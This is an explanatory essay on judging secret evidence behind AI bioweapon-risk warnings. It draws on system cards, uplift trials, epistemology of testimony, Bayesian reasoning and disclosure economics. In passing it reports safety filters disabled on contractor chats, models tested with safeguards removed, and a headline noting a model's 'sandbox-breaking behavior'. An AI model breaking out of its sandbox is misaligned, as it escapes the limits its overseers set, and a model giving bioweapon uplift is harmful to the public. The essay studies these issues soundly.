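# How outsiders should weigh expert warnings about AI and biological weapons when the evidence is secret

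## Claims about AI and biological weapons that the public cannot check

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, learn a lot of biology from the papers and online discussions in their training data. Since at least 2023, the companies that build them have warned that this knowledge could help someone make a biological weapon. By July 2025, every safety framework published by a leading AI developer mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believe that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years.

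Very few people have seen the evidence behind the most serious warnings about AI and biological weapons. An outsider is anyone who must judge a claim without access to the evidence behind it, such as a legislator voting on a safety law or a scientist from another field. A claimant is the person or organization that makes the claim and says it has seen the evidence. Withheld evidence is evidence that the claimant says exists but does not publish.

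The reason most specific to this subject is that the evidence can be an information hazard, which is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. A working recipe is the obvious example. A test report can be one too, because if it details where a model helped most, readers can learn what to ask the model.

### Uplift, and the thresholds that developers set

Most of the warnings depend on claims about uplift, or how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with the other tools available. A model that accurately reproduces a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. An experimenter needs a comparison group to measure uplift.

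Anthropic ran trials of this sort on its Claude 4 models. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans. Anthropic reports that the Claude group scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. A 2023 experiment with a similar design and older models found no statistically significant difference.

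The company concedes that writing a plan is very different from carrying it out in a laboratory. Its 2024 laboratory pilot found no sign of uplift. However, the pilot had eight participants and fairly basic protocols, and the internet-only group also did surprisingly well, so it provided little evidence either way.

Developers commit to acting on findings like these by setting safety thresholds in advance. A safety threshold is a capability level at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes this as an if-then commitment, in which the company brings in stricter protection against misuse and theft if a model exceeds a certain capability.

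Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of a handful of world-leading specialists.

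OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its levels High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model is High in this field if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it could be connected to equipment and complete the whole engineering cycle without human involvement. These levels roughly match CB-1 and CB-2, respectively. OpenAI measures High against the tools of 2021, so a model could show more uplift on that measure than in a trial whose control group has today's internet. A claim that a model "crossed the threshold" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which company's threshold it refers to, and which version.

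### Four kinds of claim

The warnings come in four forms, and an outsider lacks something different in each case.

One kind of claim is a test result, such as "this model helps people do X." On June 9, 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model, for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same model with extra filters for general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company also judged that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold.

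Another such claim is that a company caught users misusing its models. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons work. Bettelheim and Owens relay the company's caveat that intent is difficult to determine.

State services also issue threat assessments, which concern what hostile people want and can do. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has given a warning of this kind.

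The last kind of claim is a researcher's statement that a dangerous route exists. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports a mild version, in which a Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that information used to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". A harder case is a specific claim, such as when a researcher tells a committee that there is a particular way around a particular safeguard but declines to describe it.

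A second laboratory could in principle repeat a test if it had the model and the questions. An incident happens only once, and the record of it is in the company's logs. A threat assessment may rest on a human source whom publication would endanger. Checking the claim about the researcher's route means learning the route, so every additional checker adds to the hazard. Outside verification is therefore most realistic for test results, so the Mythos 5 card is a good place to see how much a claimant can publish.

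### What the Mythos 5 card contains

The card is over 300 pages long, and its chapter on chemical and biological risk is more informative than a reader might expect from the phrase "secret evidence". The table shows the main biological evidence. "Red teaming" means that experts test whether the model gives dangerous help.

| Evidence | What Anthropic published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks, run automatically | Scores of 0.77 and 0.91; the company counts anything above 0.80 as notable | The task materials and the grading rubric |
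| Virology laboratory questions with images | A score of 0.56, against an expert average of 0.221 | The questions |
| Biological sequence design and prediction | Results against 57 skilled human participants: above the 75th percentile on design and the 90th on prediction | The sequences and what they do |
| Exercise on defending a crop against a disease | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams; they took 16 hours over work that graders put at 40 to 95 working days without AI | The strategies and the individual grades |
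| Weapons scenario trial, five teams of three | Participants' own reports of "moderate-to-high" uplift on most steps; no plan was free of critical gaps | The plans, the graders' scores, the class of agent that all five teams chose |
| Expert red teaming | Verbal ratings, such as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist | Rubric scores, transcripts, most reviewers' names |

Every automated test has a result that a reader can compare with something, but the exercises in which people worked on weapons are described only with adjectives. Those exercises bear most directly on the sentence about well-resourced threat actors, so an outsider has to take the central claim largely on trust. Anthropic names three pieces of evidence as the strongest in favor of CB-2: the crop exercise, a test of predicting how modified virus shells behave, and the red teaming. The first two have published results.

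Some of the gaps are not caused by secrecy. The card describes no comparison teams for the weapons scenario trial, so "uplift" there means the participants' opinion of how they would have done without the model. A parallel chemistry trial did compare seven chemists using the model with three using only the internet, and Anthropic reports a significant difference but gives no figures. The company also states that it could not test in a laboratory whether the biological designs would work, so by its own account there is no decisive proof on this point, even in secret files.

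Anthropic says it judged CB-2 not crossed because the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and tended to carry out plans whose flaws it had already detected. These are judgments, and the company calls the verdict much less clear than for earlier models. It set marks in advance for the automated tests, but no score or combination of scores decides CB-2. A company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision. An outsider with the complete file would still have to decide what "substitute for" means.

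Anthropic had also just revised the wording of the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic (2026) dates the revision to May 26, two weeks before the card, and says the new wording better matches the threat of concern. The older text referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that follows changes in companies' documents. The record notes that Anthropic calls the change a clarification, while a Russian trade-press article, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), calls it a softening.

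The skeptics have a point here. Anthropic writes in the card that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel weapons and materially improve their chances. That sounds close to what the older wording described. The newer wording may still be better, since almost any good research tool "assists" an expert team. But "below the threshold" in June 2026 referred to a threshold that had changed in May, as anyone could learn from public documents.

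### Why claimants withhold evidence

The most obvious reason to keep evidence secret is that publishing it could be dangerous, and for weapons plans that is plainly a good reason. There are at least five others. Classification, a state's legal restriction on who may see information, binds officials and can bind companies that work with them. Privacy matters in incident reports, which draw on the conversations of real users, some of whom may be innocent. Contracts with outside testers can limit what either side publishes. Trade secrets cover how a company trains its models and builds its filters. Finally, those who hold the evidence may be embarrassed by a badly run test or a safeguard that failed.

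Test-makers also keep material secret to make their results more credible. Dyno Therapeutics, the company that supplied the sequence tests in the Mythos 5 card, has never published the sequences, so no model can have learned the answers in training.

Outsiders who see that a paragraph has been deleted cannot tell whether it described a dangerous method or a botched experiment. Two or three reasons for secrecy may apply to the same passage, and a claimant will naturally cite the most respectable one. Even a frank admission that something is missing may not help much. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the company's August 2026 risk report, and according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, the resulting review faulted the report for omitting the most informative incident entirely. The company called the criticism fair and published it. Readers of that account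 know that an incident was left out and roughly how much the omission matters, but they cannot tell why it was left out.

A third party who has read the full version can reduce the uncertainty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of an earlier risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark where unpublished evidence influenced its conclusions. The review covered AI research, not biology, but the same method can be used for claims about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has sections on redaction and external review.

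### Sincere, right, and what to do about it

People who argue about these warnings tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the experts are sincere, whether they are right, and what anyone should do.

A 2026 case shows that a warning can be honest and still wrong. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons help had not been running on conversations with contractors who rate its models. The lapse began in May 2025, and the company found it only in April 2026. In February 2026, it had published a risk report that did not treat those contractor platforms as a source of risk at all. If the company's account is true, it believed what it wrote in that report but was wrong, so neither accusing it of lying nor defending its honesty would address the problem.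 Conversely, a lobbyist who exaggerates a danger for money may be describing a real one.

Whether to act on a warning depends on what the safeguard costs and how much harm it would prevent, as well as on how likely the warning is to be true. When Anthropic put stronger protections on its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025, it did not claim that the model had crossed the threshold, but said that it could no longer confidently rule this out. An invented example shows why that can be reasonable. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $500 million if the warning is true, but nothing if it is false. The safeguard is worth having if the probability that the warning is true exceeds 0.2%. A legislator who puts that probability at 5% should vote for the safeguard, even though they think the warning is very probably wrong. If the safeguard would prevent a loss of only $500,000, it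 would not be worth having even if the warning were certainly true.

Outsiders still have a fair amount of evidence for deciding whether to believe a claim. Its exact wording is public, as are earlier versions of the definitions behind it. The claimant's record with previous warnings is often public too, as is who gains if people believe this one. Some claimants also give something up. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocks most biology research tasks, which makes it somewhat less useful to paying customers, although Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about 40% from the version before. Other organizations sometimes have their own access. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and a firm called Frontier Design all tested that model before release. Outsiders can also observe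 the choice to withhold evidence. How much weight each of these clues deserves depends on how different things would have looked if the claim were false.

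## What an expert's word is worth when the evidence is hidden

If a company announces that its new model could help a trained team build a biological weapon, and publishes nothing else, an outsider has only the company's word to go on. Philosophers call this testimony, and have argued since the eighteenth century about whether a listener needs a reason to accept it.

### Whether witnesses have to earn trust

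David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony deserves belief only because experience shows that witnesses are usually right. He also listed reasons to be suspicious of testimony, including that the witness has a personal stake in the claim.

In 1764, Thomas Reid argued against Hume that trust comes before experience. Small children believe nearly everything and learn caution later. If trust came from experience, they would be the most skeptical people and would grow more trusting with age. Reid concluded that people have a natural disposition to believe one another, and that a listener may rely on it until there is reason to doubt the speaker.

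Reid's modern successors include the philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, quotes Burge's principle that people are entitled to accept what others present to them as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Goldman isn't sure anyone needs such a principle. A young child can usually see what a speaker is looking at, so the child may get good early evidence that people talk about things they are in a position to know.

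Hume's view fits better when the person making a claim has a stake in it. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero considers a listener who knows that the speaker is an expert and that their interests diverge. A company selling a model or a security service defending its budget is such a speaker. Guerrero points out that philosophers have mostly had in mind cases like a stranger giving directions, where the speaker has no particular reason to mislead. When interests diverge, he argues, the listener has to look into the speaker before belief is justified. He adds that even a true statement from someone who knows it is true may not give the listener knowledge, because the listener could easily have met a similar speaker who was bluffing and would have believed that one too.

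In practice the two camps reach similar conclusions. Burge's principle lets people accept what they are told unless they have a "stronger reason" not to, and an expert's known stake in the matter is an obvious candidate for such a reason. Goldman notes that this default doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, since nobody can believe both.

Hume's view is hard to apply here because it bases trust in witnesses on experience of how often such witnesses are right, and outsiders have checked very few claims about withheld evidence. They have to rely on similar cases, such as how well companies' unpublished test results held up when someone else repeated the tests. Their conclusion will depend a good deal on which cases they choose.

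Goldman describes sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone names the make and color of each passing car. It seems reasonable to believe them until you open your eyes and find that they are wearing a blindfold. When evidence is withheld, outsiders can't check an expert's claims against it, but they can often find out whether the expert was in a position to know. Anthropic's admission that it could not test Mythos 5's biological designs in a laboratory is information of this kind.

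### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman mainly asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, without first becoming an expert. He lists five things a novice can use: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, the experts' interests and biases, and their past records. Secrecy weakens some of these much more than others.

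Secrecy does the most harm to arguments as a way to judge experts. Even in an open debate, a novice can't check technical premises, but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman takes this as a modest sign of greater expertise. He concedes that a polished speaker can fake it, and Guerrero observes that a good coach trains a witness to answer confidently whether or not the witness has an answer. Secrecy removes this sign, because a claimant who replies "I can't discuss that" may have a conclusive answer or none. The critic can't rebut a file he has never read, so the audience would see much the same exchange whichever of them was right.

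Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds weight to a claim only if that expert would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A disciple who repeats whatever his teacher believes adds nothing. Experts who endorse a warning without having seen the evidence may be in the same position.

Secrecy weakens appraisals less, because outsiders can still check experts' degrees, posts and reputations if the claimant names them. Anthropic didn't name most of its reviewers for Mythos 5. Guerrero also separates whether someone is an expert from whether she is being sincere and whether this particular statement is reliable. A doctorate in virology is mostly evidence of the first. An appraiser who has read the withheld evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's earlier risk report, can help assess whether the statement itself is reliable.

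Experts' interests usually stay visible too, and Goldman counts them among the easiest facts for a novice to find. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Those studies were published and open to criticism from other researchers, and there is little reason to expect a sponsor's influence to shrink when nobody can read the study. But as Guerrero says, nearly every expert has some interest in being influential or well known, so finding an interest rarely settles whether to trust that expert.

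Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence for deciding whether to trust that expert. In 2001, only a specialist could judge the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking at the sky. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

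Outsiders may never be able to check a warning about biological weapons. The evidence stays secret, and if the safeguards work, no attack happens, which is also what people would see if the warning had been false. Levy (2024) gives a similar example in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. If your new brake pads work, you know that your mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

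Guerrero would judge experts by their record of integrity as well as their record of success. His warning signs include refusing to disclose data or methods and refusing to let other experts assess the work. In ordinary science these count heavily against a researcher, but an honest researcher with a dangerous finding also refuses to publish it. On this subject, a refusal to publish is therefore weak evidence against the claimant, while a refusal to show the evidence to a qualified reviewer who has agreed to keep it secret is much stronger evidence. Other signs on Guerrero's list need no adjustment, such as repeating a publicly refuted claim without replying to the refutation.

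### Levy's case for giving up

Levy argues that the five sources can't do what Goldman wants even when nothing is secret. Judging whether a consensus is independent enough, or whether a source of funding distorts research, takes expert knowledge of how the field works. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert passes judgment in another field, as when a virologist decides whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its economic costs. Such judgments are usually unreliable. Levy thinks a novice who tries to rank experts is doing the same thing with even less preparation.

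On his account, people use these criteria to extend trust they already have. People who trust rival institutions instead of the major universities also look at credentials, but they trust the experts those institutions promote rather than university professors. People who end up believing the wrong experts usually haven't skipped a step, so telling them to check more carefully won't help.

METR's review of redacted passages will reassure readers who already trust METR, but not those who think its staff are too close to the AI companies. It would take a lot of inside knowledge to show which group is right.

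However, Levy is mostly concerned with long-running disputes, such as the one over climate change, in which a novice has to pick the right side and both sides have impressive people. Someone weighing a warning about AI and weapons may need to settle much less. A legislator considering a cheap safeguard only has to decide whether the chance that the warning is right justifies the cost. Some of the useful facts also take no expertise to check, such as whether a trial had a comparison group or whether a company has reworded a threshold.

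Levy proposes changing institutions rather than novices. When trade grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules partly replaced personal reputation. He wants similar institutions for knowledge, so that the signals people already follow match reliability more closely. Guerrero proposes, more concretely, a public database of experts with their records of success and integrity. A court or legislature could draw names from it at random, which would stop either side from picking its favorites.

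Choosing reviewers at random looks especially useful when evidence is withheld. Whoever makes a claim can generally choose who sees the files behind it. Outsiders would learn more if someone else drew the reviewers at random from a pool of qualified people who had already agreed to keep the evidence secret.

### Having more evidence and judging it better

Some experts deserve deference because they have more information than the listener, and others because they are better at interpreting it. The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, called the first kind database experts and the second kind analyst experts. A friend who has already seen the final score is a database expert on the match, even if she doesn't understand the game. A good diagnostician who reads the same chart as everyone else is an analyst expert.

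Deferring to a pure database expert means adopting her probability as it stands, while deferring to an analyst expert means adopting the probability she would give based on *your* evidence. Many real experts are both. Grundmann, in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who has more evidence than most people, reasons from it better than they do, and is also good enough at it in absolute terms.

"If you had seen what I've seen, you would agree with me" is an appeal to database expertise. It is persuasive because outsiders readily accept that the expert has seen more than they have, and Anthropic does have transcripts that outsiders lack. But someone still has to interpret them. The five teams in the Mythos 5 weapons scenario reported that the model helped them on most steps, and it takes judgment to infer from that what a real team could do in a real laboratory. A junior employee with access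 to every file might judge this badly, while a retired weapons inspector with no access might judge it well if she were given the files. An expert's claim is therefore only as reliable as the weaker of two things, the expert's access to the evidence and their ability to interpret it.

In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi collects experiments in which experts show the same biases as novices. Judges' assessments of legal cases shift toward irrelevant numbers they saw first. Physicians choose differently between treatments when an experimenter describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. Expert programmers tend to run tests that would confirm what they already believe about their software, which should worry anyone who tests AI models for a danger they expect to find. Mizrahi had argued earlier that experts often forecast and diagnose no better than novices,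 and he concludes that nobody has yet justified treating an expert's judgment as evidence.

That goes too far, because people can share a bias without being equally inaccurate. A physician who can be swayed by wording may still diagnose far better than her patients. Mizrahi asks whether anyone would trust a watch that is right 55% of the time. Probably no one would, but a source that is right 55% of the time on yes-or-no questions is still slightly better than a coin flip. His studies do undermine the idea that people who have a secret file can be relied on to read it correctly.

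### Whether evidence of evidence is evidence

The philosopher Richard Feldman coined the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence". Anyone who believes a warning because of withheld evidence relies on something like this principle. A company's statement is evidence that a file exists, and the file is evidence that its model is dangerous, so the statement should also be evidence of the danger.

Evidence that someone has evidence for a claim is not always evidence for the claim itself. Fitelson (2012), in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, gave a counterexample that goes roughly as follows. Someone draws a card at random from a standard deck, and a friend of yours looks at it. You learn only that the card is black. This doubles the probability that it is the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. You therefore have evidence that your friend has seen the ace of spades, and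 seeing it would be conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. But the probability that the card is an ace is still 1 in 13, because a card's color has nothing to do with whether it is an ace.

Learning that the card is black makes one piece of evidence more likely (your friend saw the ace of spades) and rules out others (your friend saw the ace of hearts or of diamonds). It doesn't change the probability that your friend has *some* evidence of an ace. Eyal Tal and Juan Comesaña used this difference to repair the principle. In their version, what you learn must make it more probable that there is some evidence or other for the claim, without also defeating that evidence.

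Suppose a former employee tells a journalist that a company's unpublished trial showed large uplift, but that the graders knew which plans came from the group with the AI system. The detail about the graders defeats the evidence of uplift, because knowing the source of each plan could have biased their scores.

Moretti (2016), in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*, claims that the repair fails as well. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, rejects Moretti's objection but offers another that he thinks succeeds.

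The principle that evidence of evidence is evidence has exceptions, so outsiders need to know when they can rely on it. William Roche's paper *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* gives a useful condition. Here, screening-off means that once you know whether the file contains the result, you learn nothing more from the company's statement about whether the model is dangerous. The statement then bears on the danger only through the file, so if it makes the result more likely, it makes the danger more likely too. Warnings often come close to meeting this condition, because someone who had read the whole file would learn little more from the company's statement.

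A truthful claim to have evidence of danger can still be very weak support for a warning. Suppose a company runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The probability of at least one alarm is about 64%, so most companies in that position could truthfully say they have evidence of danger. An outsider needs to know how many tests the company ran and how all of them came out. The Mythos 5 card is worth more than a bare warning partly because Anthropic published both the virology score that exceeded its own mark and the one that fell short of it.

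### Putting a number on a warning

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a warning should change an outsider's mind. The outsider starts with a prior, which is the probability they give a claim before hearing the warning. They then update it using the warning's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the warning if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The calculation is simplest in odds, where a probability of 10% becomes 1 to 9.

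*odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio*

All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Prior | Chance of a warning if the claim is true | Chance of a warning if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 25% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10 | about 53% |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10 | about 9% |

In the top row, odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. The claimant in the middle row takes the outsider past even odds just by raising fewer false alarms, even though it is no better at spotting real dangers. It is usually more informative to ask whether experts would give the same warning if there were no danger than whether they would speak up if there were one, though people who defend a warning often argue the second point. A claimant that profits when people believe its warnings may well raise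 more false alarms.

The bottom row surprises many people because the claimant is fairly reliable, yet the warning is still probably wrong. Out of 1,000 claims with a prior of 1%, 10 are true, and the claimant warns about 9 of them. The other 990 are false, and the claimant warns about roughly 89 of those. So 9 of the 98 warnings are correct.

By the same arithmetic, a claimant's poor judgment can greatly weaken its warning as evidence, even when the evidence behind it is good. Suppose a file contains a striking result with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.09 if it is false. An outsider with a prior of 10% who read that result would move to 53%. Now suppose the outsider can't read the file, and the claimant always warns when the result is there but also warns in one out of five cases when it is absent. The probability of a warning is then 0.92 if the claim is true and about 0.27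 if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 3.4, and the outsider ends up at 27%. As long as screening-off holds, the warning can never be stronger evidence than the best result the file might contain, and it will usually be weaker.

Outsiders should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Someone who has already raised her estimate after reading the published scores for Mythos 5 shouldn't raise it again by the full amount when she learns that Anthropic drew a conclusion from those scores. Her likelihood ratio should compare how probable that conclusion was under each hypothesis, given everything she had already read. If the published scores made the conclusion almost inevitable, hearing it should hardly change her estimate.

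### When to adopt an expert's probability

If a good weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, most people should just accept that estimate. Grundmann defends this kind of deference to experts in general. He argues that the expert has already weighed more evidence than the layperson, and weighed it better, so adding the layperson's own reasons would only make the answer worse. He notes that another philosopher, Jennifer Lackey, disagrees and treats experts as advisers whose opinions carry a lot of weight but don't override all other considerations. Grundmann himself makes an exception for supposed experts who show signs of dishonesty, bias or a vested interest.

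An outsider should adopt an expert's probability if the expert knows everything relevant that the outsider knows and more, reasons from it at least as well, started from a prior the outsider can accept, and states what she believes. The forecaster meets these conditions. A company warning about its own model has an interest at stake, may not share the outsider's prior, and often doesn't state a probability. When Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, it might have meant a probability of 5% or 50%.

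People tend to underestimate how much the starting point, or prior, matters. Suppose two people have the same prior and update it by Bayes' rule, each on different private information. Suppose also that their resulting probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that the two numbers must then be equal, even if neither person has seen the other's evidence.

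This can look like an argument for deferring to people who base their claims on secret evidence. If rational people can't knowingly disagree, an outsider who hears the company's view and still rejects it would seem irrational.

But the theorem depends on the common prior. The two outsiders in the lower rows of the table start at 10% and 1%, hear the same warning, and agree that its likelihood ratio is 10. Even if they tell each other everything they know, they will still end up at 53% and 9%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and the rule doesn't determine which prior was better.

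A public warning doesn't create common knowledge of both numbers either, since the company never learns what each member of the public concluded. Even perfect agreement may leave the evidence unused. If two people each see one of two coin tosses and are asked how likely the coins are to match, each will say 50%, even after hearing the other say the same. They agree, but they would know the answer if they told each other what they had seen.

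An outsider should want to know how probable a claimant thought a danger was before seeing the secret evidence, as well as after. Suppose that two laboratories both put the probability of a danger at 60% after running secret tests. The first had put it at 40% beforehand, so its results multiplied the odds by only 2.25. The second had put it at 5%, so its results multiplied the odds by 28.5. An outsider who starts at 10% and trusts both laboratories to interpret their own results should move to 20% on the first laboratory's word, or to 76% on the second's. Either laboratory could publish its starting figure without revealing anything about how to make a weapon.

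## What the decision to withhold evidence reveals

When a laboratory withholds a number it could safely publish, outsiders can observe that choice. Economists have studied such choices since the early 1980s, mostly in companies that know more about their products or profits than buyers and investors do. Their basic result is that outsiders should assume anyone who stays silent is hiding something unfavorable, but it depends on conditions that don't always hold for evidence about biological weapons.

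### Why silence looks bad

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument, which economists call unraveling, in 1981. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains it plainly. The firm with the best news discloses it, so the audience concludes that any silent firm has worse news. That gives the firm with the second-best news a reason to disclose too, and the same reasoning then applies to each firm after it.

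Suppose ten companies issue warnings, each with evidence of a different whole-number strength from 1 to 10. (The numbers in this and the worked examples below are invented.) Every company wants outsiders to think its evidence is strong, and publishing the evidence has no downside. If all ten stay silent, outsiders can only assume the average strength, 5.5, so the companies at 6 and above do better by publishing. The average for the remaining companies is then 3, so those at 4 and 5 publish too. Then the company at 3 does, followed by the company at 2. Only the company at 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, and outsiders can infer from its silence that its evidence is at level 1.

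The argument holds only if outsiders know the company has evidence, they interpret that evidence as the company does, and the evidence can be checked. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, calls checkable evidence hard information, which a firm can withhold but can't misreport. An AI company that has run a trial has score sheets and transcripts, so it usually has hard information it could disclose.

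The meaning of an omission also depends on what the claimant wants people to believe. Anthropic's Mythos 5 card contained both a warning about well-resourced attackers and a reassurance about novel weapons, but the company left out the expert red-teamers' scores. The omission suggests that the scores were less alarming than the text if the company mainly wanted readers to believe the warning, and more alarming if it mainly wanted them to believe the reassurance. An outsider who doesn't know which mattered more to the company can't learn much from the omission.

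### When silence has an innocent explanation

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the economist Ronald Dye explained why real companies keep quiet more often than this argument predicts. He considered information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change a firm's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, investors can't be sure that a silent manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who has no forecast.

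An information hazard can also keep a company's silence from revealing that its evidence is weak. Suppose there are now many companies at each of the ten levels, and the hazard stops half the companies at each level from publishing. Their evidence averages 5.5. The other companies publish if their evidence is at level 5 or above and keep quiet if it is at levels 1 to 4. The evidence of all the silent companies then averages about 4.6, whereas outsiders could put a silent company at level 1 when everyone could publish.

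A simpler version shows what outsiders need to estimate. Suppose half of all claims rest on strong evidence and half on weak evidence. People with weak evidence always withhold it, while those with strong evidence publish it unless it is too dangerous to release. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 such claims.

| Share of strong cases that hazard blocks | Strong cases withheld | Weak cases withheld | Chance that a withheld case is strong |
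|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 500 | 44% |
| 20% | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| 5% | 25 | 500 | about 5% |

The right inference from secrecy depends almost entirely on how often the danger of releasing strong evidence prevents its publication. If the danger blocks 80% of strong cases, an outsider who gave the evidence a 50% chance of being strong should lower that estimate only slightly. If it blocks 20%, the evidence is probably weak. If it blocks every strong case, the estimate should stay at 50%, so under these assumptions secrecy can never count in a claimant's favor.

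Withholding evidence can suggest that a case is strong if some claimants publish their weak cases, as Anthropic did when it admitted that its findings on Claude Opus 4 were inconclusive. Suppose there are 500 strong cases and 500 weak ones, and that claimants publish 60% of the weak cases while 80% of the strong ones are too hazardous to publish. Then 400 strong cases and 200 weak ones stay hidden, so a withheld case has a 67% chance of being strong. Outsiders should therefore trust a company's secret evidence more if it regularly publishes unimpressive results.

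If a researcher withholds evidence because she mistakenly believes it is dangerous, the effect on this calculation is the same as if it were dangerous. Even senior biosecurity experts disagree about what is too dangerous to share, and some of them surely withhold findings that would do no harm. A researcher who withholds all her evidence, strong or weak, reveals nothing about its strength by doing so. She may be too cautious, but an outsider has no reason to conclude that she is bluffing.

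### How people react to the word "secret"

The disclosure argument mostly gives outsiders reasons to discount secret evidence, but people in experiments have tended to give it more weight. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested how Americans judge information about foreign policy when they are told it is secret.

In the first of three experiments, 97 people recruited online evaluated foreign politicians running for office. They gave more weight to information labeled secret than to information labeled public.

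The second used two real policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council. The papers took opposite positions on whether the United States should try to stop a sale of fighter jets, which the Lowy Institute identifies as Belarus's sale to Peru. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified. On a scale from 1 to 11, participants rated the quality of the "secret" paper 7.46 on average and the "public" one 6.93, according to Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* The difference is about half a point, or 5% of the length of the scale.

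In the third experiment, participants read a 1978 National Security Council memo about selling jets to Taiwan. Those who thought it had been secret found it more accurate and useful. The researchers' New York Times article, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, reports that they also considered the council's decisions wiser.

The participants may not have been making a mistake. A commenter on Richey's post signed himself Dick Heuer, the name of a CIA veteran known for his work on analysts' biases. He objected that a preference for secret information is a bias only if secret information is no more accurate than public information. The researchers had assigned the labels at random, but the participants had no way to know that, and outside the experiment spies do sometimes find out things that newspapers don't.

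However, this habit is a poor guide to public warnings about AI. Officials wrote the 1978 memo for one another and weren't using its secrecy to persuade anyone. The participants could also read the memo themselves. A company that cites an unpublished trial in a public warning is trying to persuade its readers, so it has a motive to hide a weak result.

Readers seem less trusting when they can see that something is missing. Dartmouth (2016) describes two experiments by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his co-authors, each with about 2,500 American participants. Everyone read a summary of the 1996 explosion of TWA Flight 800, which investigators attribute to fuel vapor and conspiracy theorists attribute to a Navy missile. Some then read three documents supporting the official explanation, others read the same documents with passages blacked out, and a control group read none.

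The complete documents reduced belief in the conspiracy theory more than the redacted ones did. Nyhan and his co-authors also concluded that the lack of an explanation for the redactions did not seem to cause the difference. A company that marks a gap "removed for safety" therefore shouldn't expect the note to regain readers' trust.

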